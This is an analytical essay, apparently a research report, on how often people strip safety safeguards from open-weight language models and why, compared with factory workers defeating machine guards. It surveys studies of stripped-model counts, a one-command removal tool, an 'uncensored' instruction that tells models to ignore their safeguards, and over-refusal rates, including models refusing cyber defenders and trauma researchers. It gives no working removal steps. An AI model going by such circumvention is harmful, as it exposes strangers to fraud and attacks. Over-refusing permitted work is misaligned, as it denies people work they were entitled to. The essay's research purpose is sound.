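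The third count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 producers known to be prolific. An AI model sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30%. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies and 547 blends of several models.

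### Why the counts differ

The biggest difference between the counts is whether they include copies. Redistributors compress stripped models so that they run on ordinary computers, and publish the result as a new repository. About 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues flagged are compressed copies, which leaves about 2,900, not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found over a different period. The number of originals is the right measure of how often somebody removes a model's safeguards, because compressing a stripped model doesn't remove any more safeguards.

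The studies also differ in which models they count. Lin and colleagues include any model that lacks safeguards, even if it never had them. At least seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are developers' own releases, including the most downloaded, which came without safeguards and has about 20 million downloads.

Keyword searches include some models that still have their safeguards and miss some whose safeguards were removed. Some models labelled "roleplay", for example, probably still have their refusals. If 30% of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were false alarms, the same share that 10a Labs rejected, about 6,000 would remain. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models whose status they had already established, and it was right only 74% of the time.

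A search also misses stripped models that nobody has labelled. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that only 67% of the models on the site have a description page. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the latest figure, more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with one of three tags for removed safeguards. That is lower than all three earlier totals, probably because it relies on tags alone and not because stripped models had become rarer.

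None of the counts is exact. 10a Labs did not check its AI classifier against human judgement, and repositories are added and deleted over time. One account that had published 936 copies has since disappeared from the site. Still, the three studies are consistent with a few thousand published removals and roughly ten thousand repositories.

### Before and after removal

A model's label does not prove that it no longer refuses unsafe requests, so two of the studies tested some of the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched the author's on 299 of a sample of 300.

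The gap is too large to be an accident, but the exact figures depend on which models were in the test. The selection favoured large, recent models from each family. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, and without it the unmodified average would be about 14%. The two groups also contain different models, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone altered anything. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the paper.)

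Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing stripped models alongside the models they came from. They used 55 harmful requests and 12 stripped models for each production method. The share of requests answered rose from 12.5% to 68.0% with one removal method and from 20.6% to 77.6% with another. Compressed copies of stripped models behaved much like the uncompressed versions, answering 68.1% of requests compared with 71.9%.

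An answer counted as compliance if it contained no known refusal phrase, so a useless answer would also count. But separate ratings of the answers' harmfulness also rose, from below 2 to above 4 on a five-point scale.

In these figures, the typical stripped model still refused between a fifth and a third of harmful requests, so its safeguards were only partly removed. A door switch with a spare actuator in it, by contrast, gives no protection. Removal may be more complete in newer models. Stokel-Walker reports a test by Anthropic in September 2026 in which a recent open-weight model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

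### Producers and redistributors

Producing stripped models and redistributing them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

Stripped models come from many producers, 61% of whom had published only one. The 22 most active producers accounted for 31% of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. Another converts models of every kind, and stripped models make up only 6% of its output. Its copies are weak evidence of demand for stripped models, since it would probably have converted them anyway.

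10a Labs' average of 2.4 copies per original is also misleading because one producer raises it. Redistributors made about 1,800 copies of that producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. The average for all other producers is about two.

Downloads are even more concentrated. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts served 60.6% of all recorded downloads of models with their safeguards removed, and 20 accounts served 85.8%. Most users evidently get these models from a few well-known sources.

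It is less clear whether users prefer originals or compressed copies. The paper attributes only 10.1% of downloads to compressed models, although they make up nearly half of the repositories. That share is probably too low, because one account served 21.5% of the downloads, and *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), an article by members of the site, reports that people use that account mainly for compressed versions. The likely cause is that the paper treated any model without a compression label as uncompressed.

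### What happened when removal became easier

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took programming skill and some knowledge of how models work internally. A new tool then reduced the job to one command. Refusals did not become more annoying when the tool came out, so a jump in removals would suggest that effort had been holding people back. The German factory studies include no similar sudden drop in the effort needed to defeat a guard.

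10a Labs found that production rose from about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In October 2025, nobody had published a model made with the tool. In November, people published 132, which was 55.5% of that month's originals.

But the tool probably did not cause all of this nearly fourfold rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people were also publishing about 155 a month by other means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled products of the tool, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made. More likely, production was growing anyway and the average of 89 hides the growth. Lin and colleagues' broader count, which includes copies, had already risen from 42 new models a month in April 2023 to 872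 in March 2025.

The November figures imply about 238 originals, 106 of them made without the tool. If about 106 were made in October, production more than doubled in a month.

Comparing the increase with general growth in open models gives a similar result. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users and models both nearly doubled in 2025. The midpoints of 10a Labs' two periods are about 13 months apart, so at that pace 89 a month would have grown to roughly 190 without any new tool. The actual figure was 338, about 1.8 times as high. Both calculations are crude, but they suggest that the tool roughly doubled production and that ordinary growth accounts for the rest of the increase.

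Other measures of growth are harder to use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of leading open models rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. But these are running totals, and from August 2025 the series no longer filters out unusual spikes, so part of the increase may come from the change of method.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted computers that run open-weight models and that anyone on the internet can reach. The daily number grew by 53.3% between February 2025 and February 2026, while the number of different models on them tripled. Depending on the measure, general growth over a year was between 1.5-fold and sixfold.

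Two other explanations would account for a sudden jump better than steady growth would. A popular new model family may have come out at about the same time as the tool, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* links earlier surges in stripped models to such releases. Counting all other altered models uploaded in the same months would help test this explanation. Producers may also have labelled the tool's products more consistently than earlier models, so that searches found more of them. Searching by hand for unlabelled models would help test that possibility.

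The running total of producers also rose, from about 640 to 1,055. Since a running total cannot fall, the number of new producers per month is more informative. It rose from about 29 to about 92. At least some people published their first stripped model once doing so became easy.

The tool also let a few people alter many models. One producer altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which suggests they were working through a list more than reacting to refusals that had frustrated them. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a model without safeguards.

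Adopters also seem to respond to ease, but of a different kind than the removal tool provides. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend models with their safeguards removed. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the removal tool existed.

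10a Labs attributes this rise to the "maturation" of a separate catalogue from which a single command installs a model. That makes sense, because application developers don't need to remove safeguards themselves if they can install a model from which somebody else has removed them. Of the applications, 43% mention the catalogue and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. But maturation has no clear date, so it is easy to credit it with a rise after the fact. AI coding assistants could also explain the rise, because they made small applications of every kind quicker to write.

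The models used in the applications are better evidence. One family of stripped models powers 499 of the applications, largely because the catalogue offers it by default. Models from the producer with the 1,800 copies power only 109. Convenience apparently strongly influences which model people choose when they want a stripped one.

### Is there a rate to compare with the factories?

The AI equivalent of the German estimates would be the share of open-weight models in use that have lost their safeguards, or the share of users who run such a model. Repository counts don't give either figure. The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were about 0.4% of the models on the site, but many of the others, such as image classifiers, have no refusals to remove. Downloads also vary widely, from fewer than 200 for about half of the site's models to millions for a few.

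Counting the people who publish stripped models is also a poor measure. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, so only about one in 12,000 has published an original stripped model. In a factory, a rate that low would mean that guards were hardly ever defeated, but one stripped model can serve everyone who downloads it.

Downloads give some indication of demand. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads of models with their safeguards removed, but had no download data for about a tenth of the repositories. The averages reported by Lin and colleagues imply about 179 million downloads, or 107 million excluding the seven developers' own releases.

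The choice of denominator matters even more. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* gives 45.4 billion downloads for the whole site by October 2025. Models that generate text made up about 9.5% of downloads from the 50 most downloaded publishers. If that share holds for the whole site, text-generating models had about 4.3 billion downloads. A much narrower denominator is downloads of the official Llama and Qwen models, from Meta and Alibaba, which totaled 649 million by September 2025 in Lambert and Brand's data.

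| Downloads of stripped models | Compared with | Stripped per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million | all downloads on the site | 0.1 |
| 43 million | estimated downloads of text-generating models | 1 |
| 107 million | estimated downloads of text-generating models | 2.5 |
| 43 million | official Llama and Qwen models only | 7 |
| 107 million | official Llama and Qwen models only | 16 |

The last two rows deliberately overstate the share of stripped models. They compare stripped models from every family with official models from only two, and they exclude many suspicious spikes from the official figures but none from the stripped figures. The most reasonable reading is that stripped models account for a few percent of downloads. Even 16 per 100 would be well below the German estimates for machines.

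We can't conclude from download counts that people remove safeguards from models less often than they defeat machine guards, because the number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of users. Somebody who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same model each time, and a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

Automated systems also inflate the download totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download of each model per user per day. This gave 2.2 billion downloads by August 2025, about a twentieth of the public total. If automated systems mostly download official models, as seems likely, then stripped models have a larger share of human use than of downloads, though nobody has published how much larger.

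These figures miss some removals. A person who strips a model of its safeguards at home has no reason to upload it, and the new tool made private removal easier too. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the stripped models in their study on five other hosting sites. Factory inspectors have the same difficulty with hidden defeats, but they can examine the machine in person.

The nearest thing to such an inspection is a scan of the internet for computers that run open-weight models and answer anyone who contacts them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a security company's study, found 175,108 of these over 293 days. At least 201, or about 0.1%, used a standard "uncensored" instruction that tells the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the scan could detect only some of the instructions. The count also doesn't show how many models had safeguards removed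 from their weights, since an instruction leaves the weights unchanged and is hardly needed once the safeguards are gone.

The same kind of scan could measure the share of these computers that hold at least one stripped model, which would be comparable to the German share of machines with a defeated safeguard. Each computer returns a list of its installed models, which researchers could compare with the lists of known stripped models. The result would describe only people who had left their computers open to the internet, often by mistake, and some of the models found may never have been used. A survey could ask people who run open-weight models which ones they used in the past week. It would have the weaknesses of the German questionnaires, but respondents would be describing their own computers.

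## Do people remove model safeguards because they get in the way?

Some people probably do, but over-refusal is unlikely to be the main reason. Current open-weight models refuse only about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. They refuse more in sensitive fields such as computer security, but the labels on safety-stripped models mention sexual content far more often than specialist work. Reducing over-refusal would therefore probably reduce demand for stripped models somewhat, but there is no good estimate of how much.

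### Three motives

Suppose a nurse asks a model how much of a painkiller is fatal, to avoid a mistake on the ward, and the model refuses. Neither the nurse nor the developer wanted it to refuse. This kind of refusal resembles a machine guard that blocks a machinist's view, because both obstruct legitimate work by accident.

Another user wants an explicit love story about two adults, which is lawful in most countries, but the developer may have decided that its model shouldn't write such things. A third user wants a script for defrauding pensioners. In both cases the developer intended the refusal, and the user removes the safeguard because it blocks exactly what they want to produce. Machine guards are different, because manufacturers don't fit them to stop machinists from making particular parts.

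A model that judges requests more accurately would help the nurse but not the novelist or the fraudster. The developer could satisfy the novelist by changing its rules, but it could satisfy the fraudster only by giving up the safeguard.

Whether a refusal is mistaken or intended depends on how the developer writes the model's rules. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad bans on topics restrict legitimate security staff too much. It proposes that the model weigh how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help defence, and consider how often legitimate users need it. Under a broad ban, a model that refuses to explain a virus to the person removing it is following its rules, although that person would still call it over-refusal.

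### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests and counting the refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a harmless request. A model that refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests has a rate of 3%.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on which requests researchers choose. Older tests use requests that only sound risky. In one such test, Meta's Llama 3 8B refused to help with a website for debatable content that focuses on freedom of speech. Al Hasan and Biswas found refusal rates on that test from 0.26% to 40.7% across 21 mostly older open-weight models.

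Recent models refuse almost none of the prompts in some of these tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that six closed models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, and 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. Neither range measures how often an ordinary user meets a refusal, because both tests consist of requests designed to make a model refuse by mistake.

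Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A search for refusal phrases can miss answers in which the model politely talks about something else. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the American company's first open-weight model, uses an AI judge instead. The judge separates plain refusals from "pivots", in which the model doesn't do what the user asked but helps with another goal, for example by offering safety advice. The judge matched the majority human label on 91.5% of 600 answers.

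An over-refusal rate also doesn't measure how much each refusal annoys the user. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. People could therefore have more reason to look for a version of one model with its safeguards removed than of another with the same over-refusal rate.

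### How often current models refuse

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Reflection AI, which gave 13 current open-weight models 100,000 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. The models refused between 1.7% and 4.3% of them and pivoted on roughly another 1%. Some of these refusals were probably correct, so the over-refusal rate should be a little lower. The publishers of the prompts had removed toxic ones, but Reflection AI thinks some harmful requests may remain.

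At a refusal rate of 2%, someone who sends 20 prompts a day gets a refusal every two or three days, whereas an interlocked door delays the machinist every time it opens.

The average hides people whose ordinary work touches on dangerous subjects. The table gives rates for several kinds of request.

| Requests | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat prompts | 13 current open-weight models | 1.7–4.3% |
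| Harmless biology questions | 13 current open-weight models | 0–2.8% |
| Clearly harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Beam | 12.3% |
| Harmless requests in a grey area | Beam | 29.2% |
| Requests from cyber defenders | Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024 | 6.6% |
| Requests from cyber defenders | two closed models from 2024 | 10.2% and 19.5% |

The two figures for Beam alone include pivots and garbled answers. They also come from a harsh test, in which about half the conversations were attempts to get around the model's safeguards and every longer conversation contained at least one harmful request. An honest user who asks one sensitive question would probably do better. Beam is also unusually cautious. It refused or pivoted on harmful requests more often than any other open-weight model in the comparison.

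*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for defensive work, but the three models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading system logs.

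Explaining the purpose did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused prompts and retried them, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick, since attackers make them too.

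These figures somewhat overstate outright refusal, because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals. All three models date from 2024, and the rates for particular tasks combine the open-weight model with two closed ones that refused more often. Still, the figures show why a security professional might want a model that never refuses.

Other specialists get refusals because of the material they work with. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of requests on average. The most common justification was that the survivors' accounts were too graphic, even though the prompts identified the users as researchers. The models almost always refused when the interviews contained slurs, even if the speaker was not insulting anyone.

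Biologists seem to have less reason to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using biological research prompts, found that the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them in the standard wording, including 91.7% of the benign ones. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1, refused 0.6% and 0%, respectively. But under one of the four alternative framings, those two refused about a third.

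An unaltered open-weight model would therefore be enough for many people frustrated by a closed service. But someone who has just had a string of refusals from a chatbot may well search for an "uncensored" model without trying the ordinary version first. They would be reacting to over-refusal by the chatbot, not by the open-weight model whose safeguards were removed, so that model's developer could do little about it.

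### What the labels on stripped models advertise

Producers often state what a stripped model is for. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models they had flagged as lacking safeguards and sorted the stated uses into ten groups. The table shows eight of these groups, and a model can appear in more than one.

| Stated use | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
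| Sexual and other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues count 1,390 models, or 12%, as made for professional tasks in coding, medicine and security. They say producers made these versions because the work involves sensitive knowledge and ordinary models refuse it, much as one would explain a defeated guard. That is plausible for medicine, but an "offensive" security model could equally serve a company testing its own network or someone breaking into other people's.

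The larger groups fit the second motive better, since most sexual fiction is lawful content that many developers disallow. But the figures overstate the size of these groups because they include compressed copies, so a role-play model that redistributors often copy is counted many times. Labels also show only what producers expect people to want, not how anyone uses a model after downloading it. Nearly half of the models are labelled "uncensored", alone or with other labels, and that label is compatible with all three motives.

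### What people build with them

Applications are better evidence of use than labels are, because the developer of an application has chosen a model for a purpose. Among the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. Only 92, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. It classed none as simply harmless, so a program that uses a stripped model to summarise contracts counts as ambiguous.

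The malicious class is also broad. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lawful erotic chatbot. The sample contained 257 cybersecurity tools, nine malware generators and the 92 sexual applications. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 in the malicious class would have to be chatbots, document tools or something else. The sorting also relied on 10a Labs' unchecked AI classifier.

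Lin and colleagues used human reviewers and got a very different result. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of applications on GitHub and found 229 that used models without safeguards. They judged most benign and only 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, which Lin and colleagues treat as a form of cybercrime. Under the three motives used here, some of the 14 would count as lawful but disallowed content, so the harmful share would be below 6%.

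The two studies used different searches, which probably explains some of the gap between 6% and 25%. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for words describing applications, which would find more programs advertised for hacking. The later study also covers a year in which such programs multiplied. Still, the gap is too large to treat either figure as the share of stripped models that people use for harm.

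10a Labs regards the missing safeguards as a deliberate choice by each application's developer. Its own data give some reason to doubt this, since the most widely used family of stripped models is popular largely because a catalogue offers it by default. The developer of a document tool may have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse to handle a police report, or may have copied an installation command from a tutorial. Inspecting the program can't show which of these happened.

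Paid services on the web differ from hobby projects on GitHub. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered hacking or malicious code. The share offering sexual role-play is inflated because part of the search used two directories of adult chatbots. Payments are better evidence of demand. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month, and 183 accounts on its forum mentioned buying a membership.

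Users of the same service have different motives. Muah.AI's rules forbid role-play about child sexual abuse, but some users wrote prompts designed to get around the ban. The same model on one site can produce both lawful adult fiction and criminal material, and a count of applications would put both in one category.

### What users and producers say

The best evidence on motive would be a survey like the German ones, with questions about what people were doing when they decided to use a stripped model. One search of research preprints and one of the web found no such survey or systematic interviews. That leaves journalism, discussion forums and producers' own statements.

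An NPR report from May 2026, published by the local station WYSU as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gives examples of all three motives. An AI security executive named cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and a terrorism researcher suggested that police could simulate attacks. Several accounts on X reported making pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored model about the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls was told about a removal tool.

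These examples show that each kind of use exists, but not how common it is. The most alarming ones came from organisations that monitor extremists and criminals, and people who post in extremist and criminal forums have reasons to boast. The examples of legitimate use came from experts describing what models without safeguards are good for, not from users whose requests had been refused.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic, gave NPR a motive that does not fit neatly into any of the three. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and fears that unrestricted models will otherwise be available only to the powerful. His complaint is about who sets the rules, so eliminating over-refusal would not resolve it. The factory operators who regarded the safeguard as harassment had a similar objection.

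A producer's public principles are also weak evidence of other people's motives. Weidmann has reason to emphasise freedom rather than pornography or fraud when speaking to a national broadcaster. The adopters who download the modified models far outnumber the producers and may not share their principles.

Criminals are more candid among themselves. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. About 62% of these advertised applications for purposes such as malicious code and erotic role-play. In the rest, experienced users mostly explained how to build a cheap substitute for commercial criminal chatbots. So the third motive is real, but the number of listings is a poor measure of how common it is, because one listing can serve many buyers and most users have no need to advertise.

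Public complaints about refusals are also rare on Hugging Face, where they might be expected. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads there about 38 popular models. Only two were about content moderation, mostly with complaints that it was too strict, while 85 were about getting permission to download a model and 61 about running it from code.

This is weak evidence against the idea that refusals are a leading frustration. People use these pages mainly for technical help, and a person annoyed by refusals can download a version with them removed instead of complaining. Half the threads came from models that handle images, sound or video as well as text. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose discussions were mainly political, such as Perplexity's version of DeepSeek R1, which was retrained to answer questions censored in China. Arguments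 about what a model should answer would have been easiest to find in those discussions.

### Do people strip the most cautious models?

If over-refusal drives removal, then among equally popular models, the ones that over-refuse most would be stripped most often. 10a Labs has a simpler explanation, that producers of stripped models choose whichever models are widely used. The Chinese share of newly published stripped repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes this rise to Qwen's popularity, not to a preference for Chinese models, but it did not compare refusal rates.

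Its figures do allow a crude comparison, which puts Llama and Qwen at about 30% of stripped repositories each. Western models account for 57% of these repositories, and Llama for 52% of the Western ones whose base model is known. Chinese models account for 38%, and Qwen for 80% of those.

In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests on one test, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8%. If people removed safeguards in proportion to over-refusal, Qwen would have to be about 14 times as popular as Llama to have as many stripped models. Both families were among the most downloaded of the period, so a gap that wide is not believable.

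This is evidence against strict proportionality, which was never likely, but a weaker effect could still exist. The comparison covers only two model families, with one small model from each, and the repository counts include copies. People may also remove Qwen's safeguards for a reason the test doesn't cover, such as refusals on Chinese politics.

Convenience seems to matter in any case. About 41% of the stripped repositories are based on models with three to eight billion parameters, the sizes that run most easily on a laptop. The jump in output of stripped models in late 2025 suggests that ease of removal matters too.

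### A better test

A proper test would follow several dozen official models for, say, six months after release and record what share of each model's downloads were of versions stripped of safeguards. The number of stripped versions alone would be misleading, because some producers strip nearly every new model regardless of how it behaves.

They would then need to know how often each model refuses three kinds of request, one for each motive: harmless requests, requests for lawful content that developers often disallow, and harmful requests. If the share of stripped downloads rises with the refusal rate for harmless requests while the other two rates stay the same, over-refusal is part of the cause. The analysis would also have to account for each model's size, quality and licence, and for whether the common removal tools work on it.

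It helps that Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation, across their 21 models, between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. They also found that refusal behavior is fairly stable within a model family, so researchers could use existing measurements for some untested models.

Popularity is harder to measure. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that Hugging Face's download figures miss anyone who uses a model through an online service. This undercounts official models most, because online services seldom offer versions with the safeguards removed. In October 2025, one large service listed 529 models, only one of which was uncensored. For models that many people use online, download figures would therefore exaggerate the share of use that goes to stripped versions.

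Successive versions of one model could provide a cleaner comparison. Reflection AI tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash. Averaged over 15 kinds of harm, the older model refused or pivoted on about 46% of harmful requests and the newer one on about 70%. On ordinary prompts, the refusal rate fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.7%.

DeepSeek thus made the safeguard much stricter without making it more of a nuisance in everyday use. If people turn to stripped models because of over-refusal, stripped versions should make up about the same share of downloads for both models. If that share is clearly higher for V4.1 Flash, the more likely explanation is that the new refusals block something people want.

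## Where does the comparison break down?

The comparison breaks down most seriously because models can be copied. Workers defeat guards one machine at a time, so halving the number who do it leaves about half as many machines unprotected. But one person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can share the modified copy with everyone else. Reducing over-refusal is therefore unlikely to prevent a copy without safeguards from existing, though it may reduce the number of people who look for one.

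Models with their safeguards removed can also harm strangers, many of their users have no supervisor, and some of those users intend harm. Factories have milder versions of all these problems.

### Who gets hurt

A worker who defeats an interlock mainly endangers themselves and others at that machine. Someone who writes a scam with a model stripped of its safeguards benefits while endangering people in other towns or countries. The scammer therefore lacks the fear of injury that makes some workers leave a guard alone.

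Fear of losing a hand may stop many factory workers from defeating their guards, even though few operators of the 202 defeated machines thought they were in much danger. The study left out everyone whose guard was still working, presumably including the workers who were afraid, so it could not detect this effect.

Defeated guards also endanger people who had no part in the decision, such as a colleague on the next shift who assumes that opening the door will stop the spindle. But they endanger only people near the machine, while a fraudulent message written by a model with its safeguards removed can reach a million inboxes.

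Most uses of a model stripped of its safeguards probably injure nobody. An unguarded blade is dangerous whatever the worker is making, but a stripped model that summarises contracts is about as harmless as the original. The average use may well be safer than the average hour at an unguarded press, though the worst uses are far more harmful. The number of stripped models is therefore a worse guide to harm than the number of defeated guards.

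### Who is watching

Factories have supervisors, safety staff and visiting inspectors. A person who runs a model on a home computer has none of these. Sokhansanj points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that no single provider can monitor how people use local models or enforce rules on their use. Some developers require a login to download their weights, but copies that other people upload may not require one, so even the download can go unrecorded.

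Factory supervision is often weak, however, because many firms tolerate the defeat of guards. The later German survey found more defeat in firms that tolerate it, and if tolerance caused the whole difference, it would raise defeat by nearly half. A private computer might be worse, because even a tolerant factory has an insurer and might be inspected.

Some users of stripped models are supervised. An employer can forbid these models on work computers and check for them. Hosting sites can also see what people upload, and because a few accounts supply most of the downloads, a site would need to watch only a few of them.

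Acting on what it saw would be harder. According to 10a Labs, stripped models persist because they are redistributed across different accounts, file formats and catalogues, so deleting the original removes only one source. One large redistributor's copies have already disappeared from Hugging Face. Comparing downloads of the same models from other accounts before and after the disappearance would show whether users gave up or went elsewhere.

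### Users who intend harm

A safe operating mode removes a machinist's reason for defeating a guard, but a better safeguard in a model gives people who want help with a crime more reason to remove it. As a model gets better at distinguishing a nurse from a poisoner, the nurse has less need for a copy with the safeguards removed, while the poisoner has more. Nothing in the factory studies corresponds to this, because a guard that is easier to work with gives no machinist a new reason to defeat it.

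Removable safeguards might not matter much if few people want to use the models for harm, but existing counts of malicious applications disagree too widely to show whether that is true. Intent is also not enough to cause serious harm. A would-be attacker may lack the skill to use a model's answers, and one who has the skill may not need a model with its safeguards removed.

A small share of the people who use a model with its safeguards removed can do most of the damage. If one user in 1,000 causes nearly all the serious harm, the other 999 could all go back to a model with safeguards without making strangers much safer. In a factory, by contrast, restoring almost any guard protects somebody, because the machine is dangerous to well-meaning people too.

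### One copy is enough

Suppose 10,000 people can strip the safeguards from a newly released model, and each has a 0.001 chance of doing so and publishing the result. If everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005, so the chance of at least one published copy is about 99.995%.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of stripping the model, the chance of at least one stripped copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table shows how this chance changes as each of the 10,000 people becomes less likely to strip the model.

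| Probability for each person | Expected number of people who strip it | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Making each person half as likely to strip the model barely changes the chance that a stripped copy will exist. Even if each person were a tenth as likely to do it, a stripped copy would still be more likely than not. To bring the chance down to 5%, the developer would have to make each person about 195 times less likely to strip the model. Nothing in the factory evidence suggests that a more convenient safeguard could do that.

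By contrast, if workers have defeated the guards on 2,000 of 10,000 similar machines, halving that rate puts 1,000 guards back into use. About half as many people then work near an unguarded hazard, whatever happens on the 1,000 machines whose guards are still defeated.

The independence assumption is important but unrealistic, because people use the same few removal tools. If those tools failed on a model, many people's attempts would fail at once. If there were a 30% chance that no available method worked on a model, the chance of a stripped copy could not exceed 70%, however many people tried. A technical obstacle that affects everyone could therefore reduce that chance much more than a change that makes each person slightly less interested in trying.

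Once somebody publishes a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, many people won't bother to remove them themselves. This reduces the number of removals but doesn't help the developer, because a stripped copy is already available.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same probability of producing a stripped copy, which makes the developer's position look slightly better than it is. If the probabilities vary but their average stays the same, the chance of at least one stripped copy rises. A single producer who strips every popular release makes a stripped copy of any such release nearly certain, and the producer who worked through 72 model families comes close to doing this.

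The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. Very large models need expensive computers, so fewer people can alter them. With 100 capable people and a probability of 0.001 each, the chance of a copy is 9.5%. But size is not much of a barrier. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology.

Making people less likely to remove a model's safeguards can at least delay the first stripped copy. Suppose the probabilities in the table refer to the first month after release, and that removals are equally likely at any time. The first stripped copy then appears after an average of about three days if ten removals are expected a month, or about a month if only one is expected. The extra weeks could help someone who needs to prepare for the model's misuse.

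In a factory, workers can copy a bypass only to a limited extent. A fitter can show ten workers how to bypass a switch, and those workers can show others, but someone still has to put an actuator into each switch.

### Producers and adopters

The worker who defeats a machine guard is usually one of the people who benefit from it. With AI models, producers remove the safeguards but adopters get most of the benefit, and the two groups have different incentives.

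People who produce stripped models may never have been annoyed by a refusal. Some object in principle to developers setting the rules, some probably enjoy the attention of having made a popular model, and some do it for money. 10a Labs describes how Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model from the creator of the Dolphin family of stripped models. Redistributors then made 73 repackaged copies of it. Customers might want such a model less if ordinary models refused less, but Venice.ai needs only enough customers to cover the cost of one removal.

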